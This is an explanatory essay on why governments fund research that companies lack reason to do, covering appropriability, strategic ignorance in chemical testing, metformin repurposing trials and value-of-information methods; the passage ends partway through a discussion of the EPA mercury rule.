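# Government funding for research that private companies have no incentive to do

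## What an information gap is, and why some stay open

An information gap is a question whose answer would improve a decision but which nobody has enough reason to answer. Gaps tend to appear where a product, pollutant or technology affects many people but studying those effects would earn little for whoever did the research. Governments fund research partly to close these gaps, and economists have studied the question of when they should do so since the 1950s.

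The diabetes drug metformin is an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1995 under the brand name Glucophage, and cheap generic copies reached the market in 2002. Over the following years, oncologists gathered tentative evidence that the drug might also treat or prevent cancer. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) recounts that no company wanted to pay for a clinical trial to find out. One oncologist was ready to begin around 2002, but her prospective commercial backers withdrew when they realised that the results would arrive after the patent had expired. A company could probably still have obtained a new patent on the use of metformin against cancer, but it would have been close to worthless, because any doctor could have prescribed the generic pill once the trial result was public. The company could not have seen which pills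 went to cancer patients, and its clearest legal claims would have been against those patients.

Researchers eventually ran randomised trials of metformin in several cancers, and most found no benefit. In MA.32, the largest trial described in the review *Is it still worth pursuing the repurposing of metformin*, more than 3,600 patients with high-risk operable breast cancer received metformin or a placebo for five years. The drug did not lengthen the time they lived free of the disease. It is still unclear whether metformin prevents cancer in people without diabetes, because much of the evidence comes from observational studies and small trials, often in diabetic patients.

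MA.32 also shows why an answer can be valuable without being profitable. A negative result helps patients and doctors, who can stop relying on a treatment that does not work, but it gives a company nothing to sell.

### Making a product and measuring what it does

Research that creates a product gives someone a thing to sell by the unit, such as a tablet or a helmet, but research that measures a product's effects produces information, such as whether a drug lowers the risk of a disease and by how much. Often the product is already on the market and sells well without that information. About one prescription in five is "off-label", meaning it is for a use the regulator has not approved, and The Incidental Economist's *How to make the most of drugs we already have* (2016) notes that the vast majority of this use lacks strong evidence of safety and effectiveness.

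The statement is hard to sell because it is valuable only when people know it. Budish and colleagues compare such findings to recipes, which are worth something only when people can follow them. A company can keep secret how it manufactures a vaccine, but not what the vaccine is for, since doctors have to know when to prescribe it and insurers when to pay. Every competitor that sells the same product gains from the finding without having paid for it. Competition among generic drugs leaves very little profit to cover the cost of a trial. Michigan Medicine's *Repurposing generic drugs can reduce time and cost to develop new treatments* cites an FDA analysis in which prices fell by 39% on average with two suppliers and by 95% with six or more.

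The line between the two kinds of research is not sharp. The trial that wins a new drug its first approval also measures an effect, and companies willingly pay for it because approval opens the way to years of exclusive sales. The important difference is whether the measurement comes with something that only its producer can sell. Budish and colleagues could observe this because a drug loses its exclusivity at a fairly predictable date while its chemistry stays the same. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014, 7% gained approval for at least one new use in the peak year, ten years before exclusivity ended. The share then fell every year and reached roughly zero once exclusivity had ended. A lack of new uses left to find is an unlikely explanation, because companies increased their investment in combination pills, which receive fresh protection, just as they stopped looking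 for new uses of the single drug.

### Public good, externality and appropriability

Economists describe the problem with three terms.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who don't pay for it. Doctors in Leeds and Lagos can both act on the same published trial result without taking anything away from each other, and neither has to pay for it.

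An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A factory that pollutes a river imposes a cost on everyone who uses the water downstream.

Appropriability is the share of a finding's value that its producer can keep. Coca-Cola keeps most of the value of its formula by locking it in a vault, while a surgeon who shows that a checklist prevents errors keeps almost none.

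Research usually produces a beneficial externality, and low appropriability makes it a large one. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the ordinary industrial case, in which a company improves a product or process and its rivals "free-ride" on the discovery. Appropriability is the most useful of the three ideas for deciding what to fund, because it varies widely from one finding to the next. Knowledge can be a public good, but a company that can keep a finding secret or enforce a patent on it can exclude non-payers for a long time.

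### The argument that markets produce too little knowledge

Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, set out the argument for basic science in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Basic research makes later inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones, so the company that pays for the research has no particular reason to expect to be the one that profits. A company spends on research until the last dollar earns it only a dollar back. If part of the benefit goes to others, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society, so some further research would be worth its cost to society even though no company will pay for it.

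Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention as a whole in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated research as the production of information and concluded, from three premises, that perfect competition would not lead to the right amount of it.

The first is risk, since nobody can foresee exactly what research will find. People in most risky trades can buy insurance, but a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed, so very little such insurance exists. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. As a result, risky projects get too little funding.

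The second premise is limited appropriability. Whoever buys a piece of information can reproduce it at almost no cost, so the seller's monopoly can end with the first sale. Using the information tends to reveal it, and employees carry it with them when they change jobs. A buyer also cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Patents help only a little. Arrow imagined that someone discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that reason, the next inventor who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals, and the people who use what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could let the discoverer charge all of them.

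Economists mostly cite Arrow on basic science, but the metal example is about measurement. The metal already exists, and the researcher has only learned something about how it behaves.

Arrow's third premise is increasing returns in use. A finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand. Once it exists, the efficient price is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to zero. Any higher price keeps out some people who would have benefited, but at a price of zero, nobody has a reason to do the research. A perfect patent would not remove this conflict, because the more effectively a company charges for its finding, the fewer people use it.

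From these premises Arrow concluded that a market economy will invest too little in research compared with an ideal, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose output serves only as an input to other research. He thought the government or a nonprofit body would have to pay for part of it. He was much less confident about how much it should pay, and could suggest nothing better than estimating future returns from past ones.

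Companies nevertheless fund a great deal of research, and the argument alone does not explain which research they fund. *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson's 1959 survey of the literature, stressed that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention. Secrecy is often enough to make that profit possible. The makers of the Zojirushi rice cooker have kept its temperature-control logic secret since the 1980s by designing the key part to be destroyed when the cooker is taken apart. Budish and colleagues cite a 1986 survey in which Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how many of their recent inventions they would have developed without patents. Firms in textiles, rubber, motor vehicles and office equipment said that the lack of patents would have made no difference, while pharmaceutical firms said they would not have developed most of their inventions.

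Even basic science is a less clear case than it looked in 1959. Nelson's later essay on his own article, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, found that most of its points had held up, except that companies and universities can and do patent some basic results. Private and public research also depend on each other. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that private money pays for virtually all modern drug development. But the companies rely heavily on earlier findings by publicly funded scientists.

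All of this is consistent with Nelson and Arrow's conclusion that companies fund too little research in total, because companies can do that and still spend plenty on a particular question. A government that used their argument to justify funding research of every kind would often pay for work that companies were about to do anyway, which economists call crowding out.

### Two conditions

A case for public money therefore has to start from the particular question, and two things have to be true of it together. The answer is worth more to society than it costs, and it is worth less than it costs to everyone able to produce it. Write *c* for the cost of the research, *S* for the value of the answer to society, and *B* for the part of that value which a given producer can expect to keep. An information gap exists when

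*S* > *c*, and *B* < *c* for every possible producer.

For a company, Budish and colleagues spell out what *B* consists of. In their model the company goes ahead only if

*T*\* × *π* − *c* ≥ 0,

where *π* is the yearly profit it would make as the only seller and *T*\* is the number of years it can expect to remain the only seller, after allowing for the chance of failure, for the lower value of later profits and for the risk that something better comes along. The company can protect its position by secrecy or by a patent, and *T*\* is the longer of the two periods. With metformin and cancer, secrecy is impossible and the patent is unenforceable, so *T*\* is zero. Budish and colleagues call this a missing market. A longer patent does not help, because the company cannot enforce the extra years either, and neither does a broader one, because it multiplies a larger profit by zero. Information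 gaps include missing markets but also milder cases, in which the company would have some years of exclusive sales and too few to cover the cost. There a longer patent might be enough.

Rough figures show how far apart *S* and *B* can be. Budish and colleagues value a successful new use of an existing drug at $0.5 billion a year to society, a deliberately conservative figure. Boyer, Chethik and Williams (2025) estimate in *From Concept to Policy* that companies might take up research on generic drugs for a reward worth about $350 million in today's money, payable only if they succeed. On these figures, one year of benefit exceeds the whole reward. But the $0.5 billion draws on estimates for new drugs in general, and it could be far too high for a particular use of a particular drug.

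The condition on *S* rules out many open questions. Often a question is open because answering it would cost a lot and would not change anyone's decision, so it can stay open.

The condition on *B* is demanding because "everyone able to produce it" includes universities, charities, insurers and groups of competitors as well as single companies. Suppose ten manufacturers share a market equally, and a trial costing $40 million would raise their combined profits by $100 million. Each would gain $10 million, so none will pay for the trial alone. Together they could pay for it and still profit, if they can agree on the shares and not too many of them wait for the others to pay. Arrow mentioned industry-funded research institutes as one way to organise this. He also noted that scientists and philanthropists often act for reasons other than money, and for them *B* includes whatever they care about.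 A large enough buyer can also have reason to pay for research alone. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid oversees health coverage for nearly 160 million people, and Boyer and colleagues propose that it fund research on generic drugs, partly because it would save money if a cheap pill kept patients out of hospital.

Companies may have an incentive to answer one question but not a closely related one. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that AI safety work may be easier to encourage outside the private sector. They also expect that companies competing to sell coding assistants may make their models easier to control, because customers want tools that follow instructions. A public funder would then have good reason to pay for some research on controlling AI systems, but no reason to fund the part that customers already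 reward.

There can also be very few possible producers. Boyer and colleagues point out that drug companies hold unpublished trial data that public funders and academic researchers cannot see, and a manufacturer may be the only party with the access needed to answer some questions about its product. For that manufacturer, *B* can be negative. If a study might uncover a harm and lead to lawsuits, new legal duties or lost sales, the company has a reason not to run it, even if it would cost nothing.

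## Why a company may gain from not finding out

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring duties, liability or lost sales. It is one of several reasons a company may leave a question about its product unanswered, and a remedy for one reason often does nothing about the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a product earns its maker a $50 million profit and brings society $200 million, including that profit, before subtracting any harm. It has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The maker would pay $20 million if someone traced the harm to the product, but without a study that would happen only one time in ten. A $5 million study would settle whether the product is harmful, and the maker would withdraw it if it were.

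| | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's expected profit | 50 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 20) = $49.8m | (0.9 × 50) − 5 = $40m |
| Society's expected gain | 200 − (0.1 × 1,000) = $100m | (0.9 × 200) − 5 = $175m |

Damages do not appear in society's row because they move money from the maker to the victims without changing the total.

The study leaves society $75 million better off and the maker $9.8 million worse off. The maker pays $5 million for the study. It also loses $5 million on average from the profit it would give up if it had to withdraw the product, but saves $0.2 million in damages. So even if a government paid for the whole study, the maker would still lose $4.8 million by running it. In the notation used earlier, *S* is $80 million, *c* is $5 million and *B* is minus $4.8 million.

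The example assumes that the maker would withdraw a harmful product. On these figures alone, it would prefer to keep selling, because it would have $30 million left even if it were sure to pay $20 million in damages. Something else has to stop it, such as a regulator, the prospect of much heavier damages for knowingly selling a dangerous product, or the managers' conscience. The more reliably these stop a company from selling a product it knows is harmful, the more it stands to lose by finding out.

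### Reasons the answer is worth little to the company

As with generic drugs, when one manufacturer of a chemical pays for a test, its rivals also benefit. In *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, Wagner (2008) argues that the company that pays gets very little in return. Buyers have no trustworthy way to tell a thoroughly tested chemical from an untested one, so a rival that skips the tests can charge less and take the sales.

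Manufacturers can avoid this problem by sharing the cost of testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary data programme in 1998, and the agency's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* records that 401 companies and 103 consortia took on 1,371 chemicals directly. A certificate that buyers trust would also help, because a company that tested its product would then have something to sell. Wagner proposes that regulators go further and reward a manufacturer that proves its product safer than a named competitor's. Cost sharing helps much less if the test is likely to show that the chemical is dangerous, because all its manufacturers may then prefer not to know.

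A company also has little reason to study harm to people who are not its customers. Someone who gets a rash from a shampoo can switch brands, but a family downstream of the factory that doesn't buy the shampoo can't put the same pressure on the company. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a 1984 study of toxicity testing in the US, found that substances people swallow or put on their bodies had generally been tested more than substances nobody was expected to be exposed to. Customer pressure could explain part of this, but so could the law, since testing had also been compulsory for longest for drugs and pesticides.

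The textbook remedy is to make the company pay for the harm, through either a tax or damages. A tax is hard for the government to set without an estimate of the harm, which the missing study would provide. A court can set damages after the harm has happened, but only if someone can show who caused it.

It is often impossible to prove what caused a harm that takes decades to appear. A cancer may have many possible causes, and the patient may have encountered hundreds of chemicals since the exposure that caused it. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006), a paper for an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, gives this uncertainty as a reason why producers have no incentive to do basic toxicity research. Delay weakens the incentive to do research even if the company is certain to be held liable. At a discount rate of 5% a year, damages of $20 million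 due in 25 years are equivalent to about $6 million today.

The testing record fits this explanation. The National Academies panel found that long, difficult and complex tests were among the types that companies and researchers ran least often. It judged that about 80% of the short-term toxicity tests were good enough not to need repeating, but only 33–50% of the long-term ones.

Governments can make harm easier to trace by keeping disease registries and monitoring what people are exposed to. Courts can divide damages among manufacturers by market share when nobody can prove whose product a victim used. But better tracing may not be enough if damages are too low. Even if the maker in the example were certain to be caught, it would still expect to earn $48 million without the study, because the damages are only $20 million. If it had to pay for the full $1 billion of harm, a one-in-ten chance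 of being caught would cut its expected profit to $40 million, the same as with the study.

### Reasons the company is better off not knowing

The obstacles so far make an answer worth little to the company, but when liability depends on what the company knew, an answer can leave it worse off. US law requires chemical manufacturers to report evidence that a product poses a substantial risk, for example that it can cause cancer or birth defects. A company that has run no tests is less likely to have anything to report. Wagner points out that a conscientious manufacturer can also attract lawsuits and regulators simply because its test results are available, while a competitor that tested nothing attracts neither.

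Strict liability removes much of this advantage, because a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it knew about it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, cite the economist Steven Shavell's 1992 result that strict liability gives companies a reason to investigate when a fixed-cost study will produce conclusive evidence. In later work they review, the result is less reliable if the study might be inconclusive. Strict liability also does not help victims trace the harm, and it cannot make a company pay money it does not have.

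The last difficulty is the limited-liability problem. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs its owners nothing. Suppose that the maker in the example is worth $80 million, including its profit from the product, and that courts would always trace the harm and order it to pay the full $1 billion. It would go bankrupt after paying $80 million, so its expected damages are only $8 million. Its expected profit is $42 million without the study and $40 million with it, so it will skip the study. A maker worth more than $100 million would run it. A large company can limit its losses in the same way by selling its riskiest product through a subsidiary that owns very little.

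Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would need to charge at least $100 million to insure the unstudied product, twice what the product earns. If a study showed the product to be safe, the insurer could charge almost nothing. The maker would then have to run the study to stay in business. This works only while the insurer can pay, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed the insurer's assets as well as the company's.

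A company may also gain from not testing its products when the law requires the regulator to prove harm before it acts. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals. But to order a company to test a chemical, the EPA generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, and often only a test could provide it. Drawing on the legal scholar Mary Lyndon's 1989 analysis of manufacturers' incentives, "Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity", Wagner argues that their rational response was to produce as little information as possible.

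The EPA made slow progress under these rules. *EPA's Chemical Testing Program*, a 1991 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had received test results on only 22 chemicals in about 15 years and had finished assessing 13 of them. By the time Wagner wrote, the agency had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 75,000 chemicals in its inventory.

Putting the burden of proof on the seller reverses the incentive. If the maker in the example could not sell an unstudied product, it would choose between earning nothing and earning $40 million. Even a one-in-five chance that the regulator would take an unstudied product off the market is enough to make the study worth paying for. Congress amended the Act in 2016. Engler (2026) told a US Senate hearing that the EPA now decides that a new chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk whenever it finds more than a low hazard.

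Heavier fines are a less dependable remedy. Figueroa and colleagues model a company that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms, so spending more on the investigation lowers its chance of having a product to sell. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, and can fine the company only for harm that someone has demonstrated. When the expected harm is not large, the regulator leaves an unstudied product on sale. The company doesn't investigate because it could only expose itself to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the unstudied product. A company that establishes the harm can avoid the ban but loses all its profit in fines, so it has no reason to investigate in that case either.

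Figueroa and colleagues suggest two ways to make companies more willing to study their products. The regulator could be allowed to ban an unstudied product even when the expected harm is small, or it could limit the fines when the expected harm is large. Both mean accepting some regulatory decisions that would otherwise be inefficient. Their model also assumes that the company cannot easily modify a harmful product. If it can, it has less to lose from finding harm. If the maker in the example could fix a harmful product for free, it would never have to withdraw it, and a grant that covered the $5 million study would be just enough to persuade it to do the study.

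### How many chemicals lack basic data

Industrial chemicals are the best-documented case of such a gap. The National Academies panel drew a random sample of 675 substances from lists with 65,725 entries, then examined 100 that had at least a minimum of toxicity data. It estimated that fully assessing health hazards would require further tests on 82% of drug ingredients, 90% of pesticide ingredients, 95% of food additives, 98% of cosmetic ingredients and essentially all industrial chemicals.

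These percentages are rough because the panel examined only 10 to 20 substances in each category and had no access to confidential company data, which matters most for drugs. A complete assessment is also a high standard. *Toxic Ignorance*, a 1997 report by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, used a lower standard from the same study, under which 78% of the most heavily used commercial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity tests.

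The EPA made its own count in 1998. It searched 11 public databases for six basic kinds of data on the 2,863 organic chemicals that companies produced in or imported into the US in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. The six kinds were short-term toxicity, toxicity from repeated doses, effects on development and reproduction, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life, and what becomes of the chemical in the environment. According to EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), 43% of the chemicals had no public data on basic hazards, and only 7% had the full set. The full set is enough to identify chemicals that need closer study, but far from enough for a complete risk assessment.

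Other counts from the same period vary widely. Applegate and Baer report that the US chemical industry's trade association put the share of chemicals with a full set of data at 47%, although others read its results as showing that 91% lacked one. They also cite a 1999 European study that found a full set for 14% of high-volume chemicals and no data for 21%.

All of these counts measure publicly available data, and companies often knew more. When manufacturers joined the EPA's voluntary programme, 59% of the existing data they submitted, representing more than 6,800 studies, had not been publicly available before. They proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points required, and covered the rest with existing studies and estimates based on similar chemicals. The 43% figure therefore overstates how much was unknown, because some of the missing studies were already in company files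 and could be published without new research.

New chemicals provide better evidence that companies often do not look for harm. A manufacturer must notify the EPA before making a new chemical and include any health and safety test data it already has. Wagner cites an EPA estimate that only 15% of these notices contained any such data.

Even this does not prove strategic ignorance. Companies make some new chemicals in such small amounts that a full set of tests could cost more than the results are worth to anyone. The National Academies panel found no data on the extent of human exposure for 36 of the 100 substances it examined. It is hard to judge whether testing a chemical would be worth the money without knowing how many people are exposed to it.

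The later evidence is mostly about the high-volume chemicals in the voluntary programme. By July 2004 companies had agreed to provide data on 2,222 of them, and 330 eligible chemicals still had no sponsor. The US inventory as a whole is much larger, at 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 are in use (J. J. Keller, *EPA releases July 2025 TSCA Inventory*, 2025).

### When companies test anyway

The unpublished studies also show that companies test many products without being ordered to. The maker in the example will run the study once skipping it costs an extra $9.8 million, which could happen in several ways.

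The most direct pressure to test a product can come from large customers. If buyers who account for a fifth of the maker's profit refuse to buy an untested product, the study pays for itself. This works only if the buyers care about the harm, can check the test, and can buy from someone else. A carmaker can insist on data about a brake component because a failure would be its own problem, but it has much less reason to ask about a solvent that evaporates near another company's factory.

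Insurers sometimes pay for the research. American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. They have good reason to, since a crash injures people immediately, the cars involved are easy to identify, and the insurers pay the claims. Few of these conditions hold for a chemical that might cause cancer thirty years later, when the company that insured the manufacturer may no longer do so.

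A scandal could also cost the maker sales of its other products, but this risk too depends heavily on whether the harm is traced. If tracing were certain, a loss of $80 million in sales on top of the $20 million in damages would be enough to make the study worthwhile. If the chance of tracing were one in ten, the lost sales would have to reach $980 million. A food company with a famous brand might well lose that much, while a manufacturer that sells an ingredient to other manufacturers has no name that the public would recognise.

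The EPA's voluntary programme suggests that fear of regulation can push companies to commit to testing. The agency told companies that it might order tests on any chemical they did not volunteer. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reported that the first round of commitments equalled nearly 20 years of progress at the earlier pace. Publicity may also have contributed, since the programme followed *Toxic Ignorance* and had the backing of the industry's trade association.

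But what the companies agreed to was fairly cheap, because most of the data they supplied came from estimates or studies they already had. The programme is therefore stronger evidence that a threat can get companies to publish data than that it can get them to do expensive new research. The programme was also hard to enforce. By July 2004, 24 sponsors were late with their plans for 47 chemicals. *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a later assessment by the Environmental Defense Fund, noted that because participation was voluntary, the EPA had limited means of making companies take part, meet deadlines or submit good data.

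## How to work out what an answer is worth

An answer is worth something to society if it leads someone to make a better decision. To value a study, economists compare the decision people would make today with the decisions they would make after each result the study could produce. The expected improvement is called the value of information. This is an estimate of *S*, which a funder can compare with the cost of the research.

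### Perfect and imperfect studies

The simplest case is a study that settles the question for certain. It lets a decision-maker choose the best action for whatever the truth turns out to be, instead of having to choose one action before she knows. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is how much better she does on average as a result.

Write *a* for the action, *θ* for the unknown fact, and *N*(*a*, *θ*) for society's net benefit from taking action *a* when the truth is *θ*. E[ ] is the average over every possible truth, weighted by its probability, and maxₐ means choosing the best action. Then

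EVPI = E[maxₐ *N*(*a*, *θ*)] − maxₐ E[*N*(*a*, *θ*)]

In the first term she learns the truth and then chooses, and in the second she has to choose before she knows.

In the earlier product example, there is a 90% chance that selling gains society $200 million and a 10% chance that it loses $800 million. That averages out at a gain of $100 million, so without a study the best choice is to sell. After a perfect study, the maker would withdraw a harmful product, for a gain of zero:

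EVPI = (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0) − 100 = $80 million

A quicker calculation gives the same figure. The study changes the decision only if the product is harmful, which has a 10% chance, and it then saves $800 million, so its expected value is $80 million.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of harmful products and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

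| | Study flags the product | Study clears the product |
|---|---|---|
| Product is harmful | 8% | 2% |
| Product is safe | 9% | 81% |

In 100 cases, the study flags the product 17 times, and the product is harmful in 8 of those. A flag therefore raises the chance of harm from 10% to 47%. Selling would then lose $271 million on average, so the maker should withdraw the product, even though the flag is slightly more likely to be false than true. A clear result lowers the chance of harm to 2.4%, and selling is then worth $176 million on average.

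The value of an imperfect study is called the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. With *x* for the result of the study,

EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ E[*N*(*a*, *θ*) | *x*]] − maxₐ E[*N*(*a*, *θ*)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the inner average uses the updated probabilities. Here the EVSI is (0.83 × 176) − 100, or $46 million, which is $34 million less than the value of a perfect study. Missed harms account for $16 million of the difference and false alarms for $18 million. At $5 million, the study still costs far less than it is worth.

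If the possible harm were $100 million, the same study would be worth nothing for the decision to sell. Even a product known to be harmful would leave society $100 million better off, so no result would justify withdrawing it. At $400 million of possible harm, a perfect study would be worth $20 million, but the imperfect one would still be worth nothing, because a product it flagged would have a 47% chance of causing the harm. That averages $188 million of harm, less than the product's $200 million benefit.

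The value also depends on what people can do with the answer. Suppose a $20 million redesign would remove the $100 million harm. Redesigning every product would not be worthwhile, because each redesign would prevent an average of only $10 million of harm. But if a perfect study showed that the product was harmful, the redesign would save $80 million, so the study would now be worth $8 million. A funder who considers only whether to ban a product can easily undervalue research that would help make it safer.

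### Ranking clinical trials

Health economists use the same formulas to work out which clinical trials are worth funding. They model the costs and health benefits of two treatments, and convert the benefits into money at a price the health system is willing to pay. Then they run the model many times with different plausible inputs. If the same treatment comes out best every time, a further trial would not change the choice. If the best treatment varies, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average loss from choosing one now, without knowing which is best.

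*Early cost-effectiveness of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) for second line treatment* applied this to advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. It compared the drug ipilimumab with TIL therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a patient's tumour, multiply them and put them back. TIL was both cheaper and more effective in 56% of the simulations, and had an 86% chance of being good value for money. Perfect information was worth almost €3 million. A health system that had to choose at once should therefore choose TIL and spend no more than €3 million on trials to check that choice.

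A trial that costs less than the EVPI may still be a poor buy. *Value of information*, an interim analysis of a trial in elderly patients, points out that the EVPI assumes an infinitely large sample and that real data are most likely worth far less. The EVPI is therefore best for ruling trials out. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, on a type of pituitary tumour, calculates the EVPI first and continues only if it is high enough to make research look worthwhile. It then estimates the value of knowing a few key inputs exactly, such as how well a treatment works, and what a study of realistic size would add.

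Economists calculate the total value of an answer by multiplying its value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment could change. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* used Dutch figures of 1,384 new patients a year with locally advanced tumours and 250 with recurrent ones. It counted patients over ten years and discounted later ones at 4% a year. If perfect information were worth €100 per patient, the total would be about €1.1 million for locally advanced tumours and €0.2 million for recurrent ones. A trial costs much the same in either group, so rare diseases tend to rank low even when doctors are just as unsure how to treat them.

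The same method can help decide how large a trial should be. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (2025) describes how researchers can compare the cost of recruiting more patients with the value of reducing uncertainty further. Recruitment should stop when adding another patient would cost more than the resulting information is worth.

A funder that did this for every proposal could rank them by value minus cost. The UK has tried the method in two pilot studies of research priorities. Sculpher (2011), in *Using economic modelling to contribute to the prioritisation and design*, argued that funders should ask whether each trial can improve later decisions. For the previous 20 years, he wrote, trials had mostly addressed clinical questions, with some economic data added. Even a careful ranking can mislead, because the formula assumes that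 people act on the result. A trial with a high EVPI is worth nothing if doctors keep prescribing the worse treatment.

### When information is worth more to its holder than to society

Nelson and Arrow were concerned that a finding is usually worth less to its producer than to society. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that it can also be worth more to its producer.

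In his example, everyone in a community will have 200 units of corn next year if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on corn in either kind of year, but nobody can change how much there will be. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his claims on bad-year corn, which only he knows to be worthless, and uses the money to buy claims on good-year corn. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The total amount of corn hasn't changed, so his neighbours lose exactly what he gains. If everyone had heard the news, prices would have adjusted and each person would have ended up with the same 200 units they started with.

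A forecast is useful to society only if people can act on it, for example by investing in a different crop. In a second version of the model they can, and a public forecast makes everyone better off. But a person still gains much more from being the only one who knows it.

People may therefore pay for research that costs more than it is worth. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to make $90 from betting on it, which wouldn't cover the cost of the race, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse will gladly share that cost. In the notation used earlier, *B* is greater than *c* for the group and *S* is less than *c*, the reverse of an information gap. The amount of private money spent on a question is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer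 matters.

Hirshleifer's argument also suggests how markets could close some information gaps. Someone who has bet on a piece of news gains by publishing it, because prices then move in his favour. An investor could pay for the $5 million product study, bet against the maker's shares if the product proved harmful, and announce the result. But withdrawing the product would cost the maker only its $50 million profit, and there is only a 10% chance of that. Even an investor who somehow captured the whole fall in the share price would make about $5 million on average, barely enough to cover the study. He would earn none of the $800 million that society would save, because there is no traded asset whose price reflects the harm avoided.

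### When nobody agrees on the probability

All of these calculations start with a probability. The 10% in the product example is an assumption, and for a new chemical or technology there may be no figure that most experts would accept.

US regulators face this problem when they compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and they often leave out the difficult numbers. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, examined 106 major regulations from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had fully quantified both costs and benefits for only two of them. For 36, they had quantified the costs but not the benefits. The practice has continued. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), 11 of the 30 major rules in one category that the White House reviewed in fiscal 2023 did not quantify either costs or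 benefits.

The law professors Masur and Posner want agencies to state a prior, the probability they give a claim before new evidence arrives, even if it is little more than a guess. They imagine a factory that starts using a substance that causes cancer in rats at huge doses. Nobody has studied its effects on people, and protective masks would cost $1 million. An economist might value the masks at zero for lack of evidence, but a safety official with decades of experience believes the substance is dangerous. When pressed, she estimates that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying of cancer from it, and that half of them will get ten headaches a year. At $6 million for each death avoided and $20 for each headache, the masks are worth $6.01 million by her estimates.

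Her numbers are guesses, but Masur and Posner argue that zero is also a guess, and a worse one, because using it ignores everything she knows. Agencies could also choose numbers to justify the rules they already wanted, for example by valuing each avoided headache at $1,000. To discourage this, Masur and Posner would make agencies publish their guesses, plan how to test them and revise them after, say, one year or five. The White House office that reviews regulations would track which agencies guess badly and give their later guesses less weight.

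In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) defends a less demanding method, break-even analysis. He ran that White House office from 2009 to 2012, and the method was already standard practice in the federal government. The agency works out how large an unknown benefit would have to be to equal the rule's costs, instead of estimating the benefit itself. For the masks, the break-even point is a risk of death of about 1 in 600 per worker. The official then only has to judge whether the risk is higher than that.

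Sunstein suggests several ways to make this judgment less arbitrary. The agency can sometimes find a lower or upper bound for the benefit, or compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as the roughly $9 million that US agencies then used for preventing one death. If it can do neither, it should say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

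One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. By his reckoning, the costs exceeded the quantified benefits by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The government pointed to benefits it had not priced, including easier parking and sparing parents the anguish of having run over their own child. It did no formal break-even analysis, which would have shown that these benefits had to be worth as much as preventing about 22 more deaths. That makes the question clearer, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether the benefits were worth that much.

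Masur and Posner object that an agency that decides the benefits are above the break-even point must have some idea of how large they are. They think the agency should say so, and they argue that once it has, it doesn't need to calculate the break-even point.

### The mercury rule

One of their own examples suggests they dismiss break-even analysis too quickly. In 2012 the EPA limited emissions of mercury and other pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants, at a cost of about $9.6 billion a year. The EPA put a figure on only one benefit of reducing mercury, which was less harm to the intelligence of children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish while pregnant. It estimated how many people lived near affected waters, what share of them caught fish and how many children they would have. This came to about 239,000 children a year, who would together lose 25,545 IQ points. The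 rule would reduce mercury deposits by about 2% and save some 510 points, which the agency valued at about $5 million.

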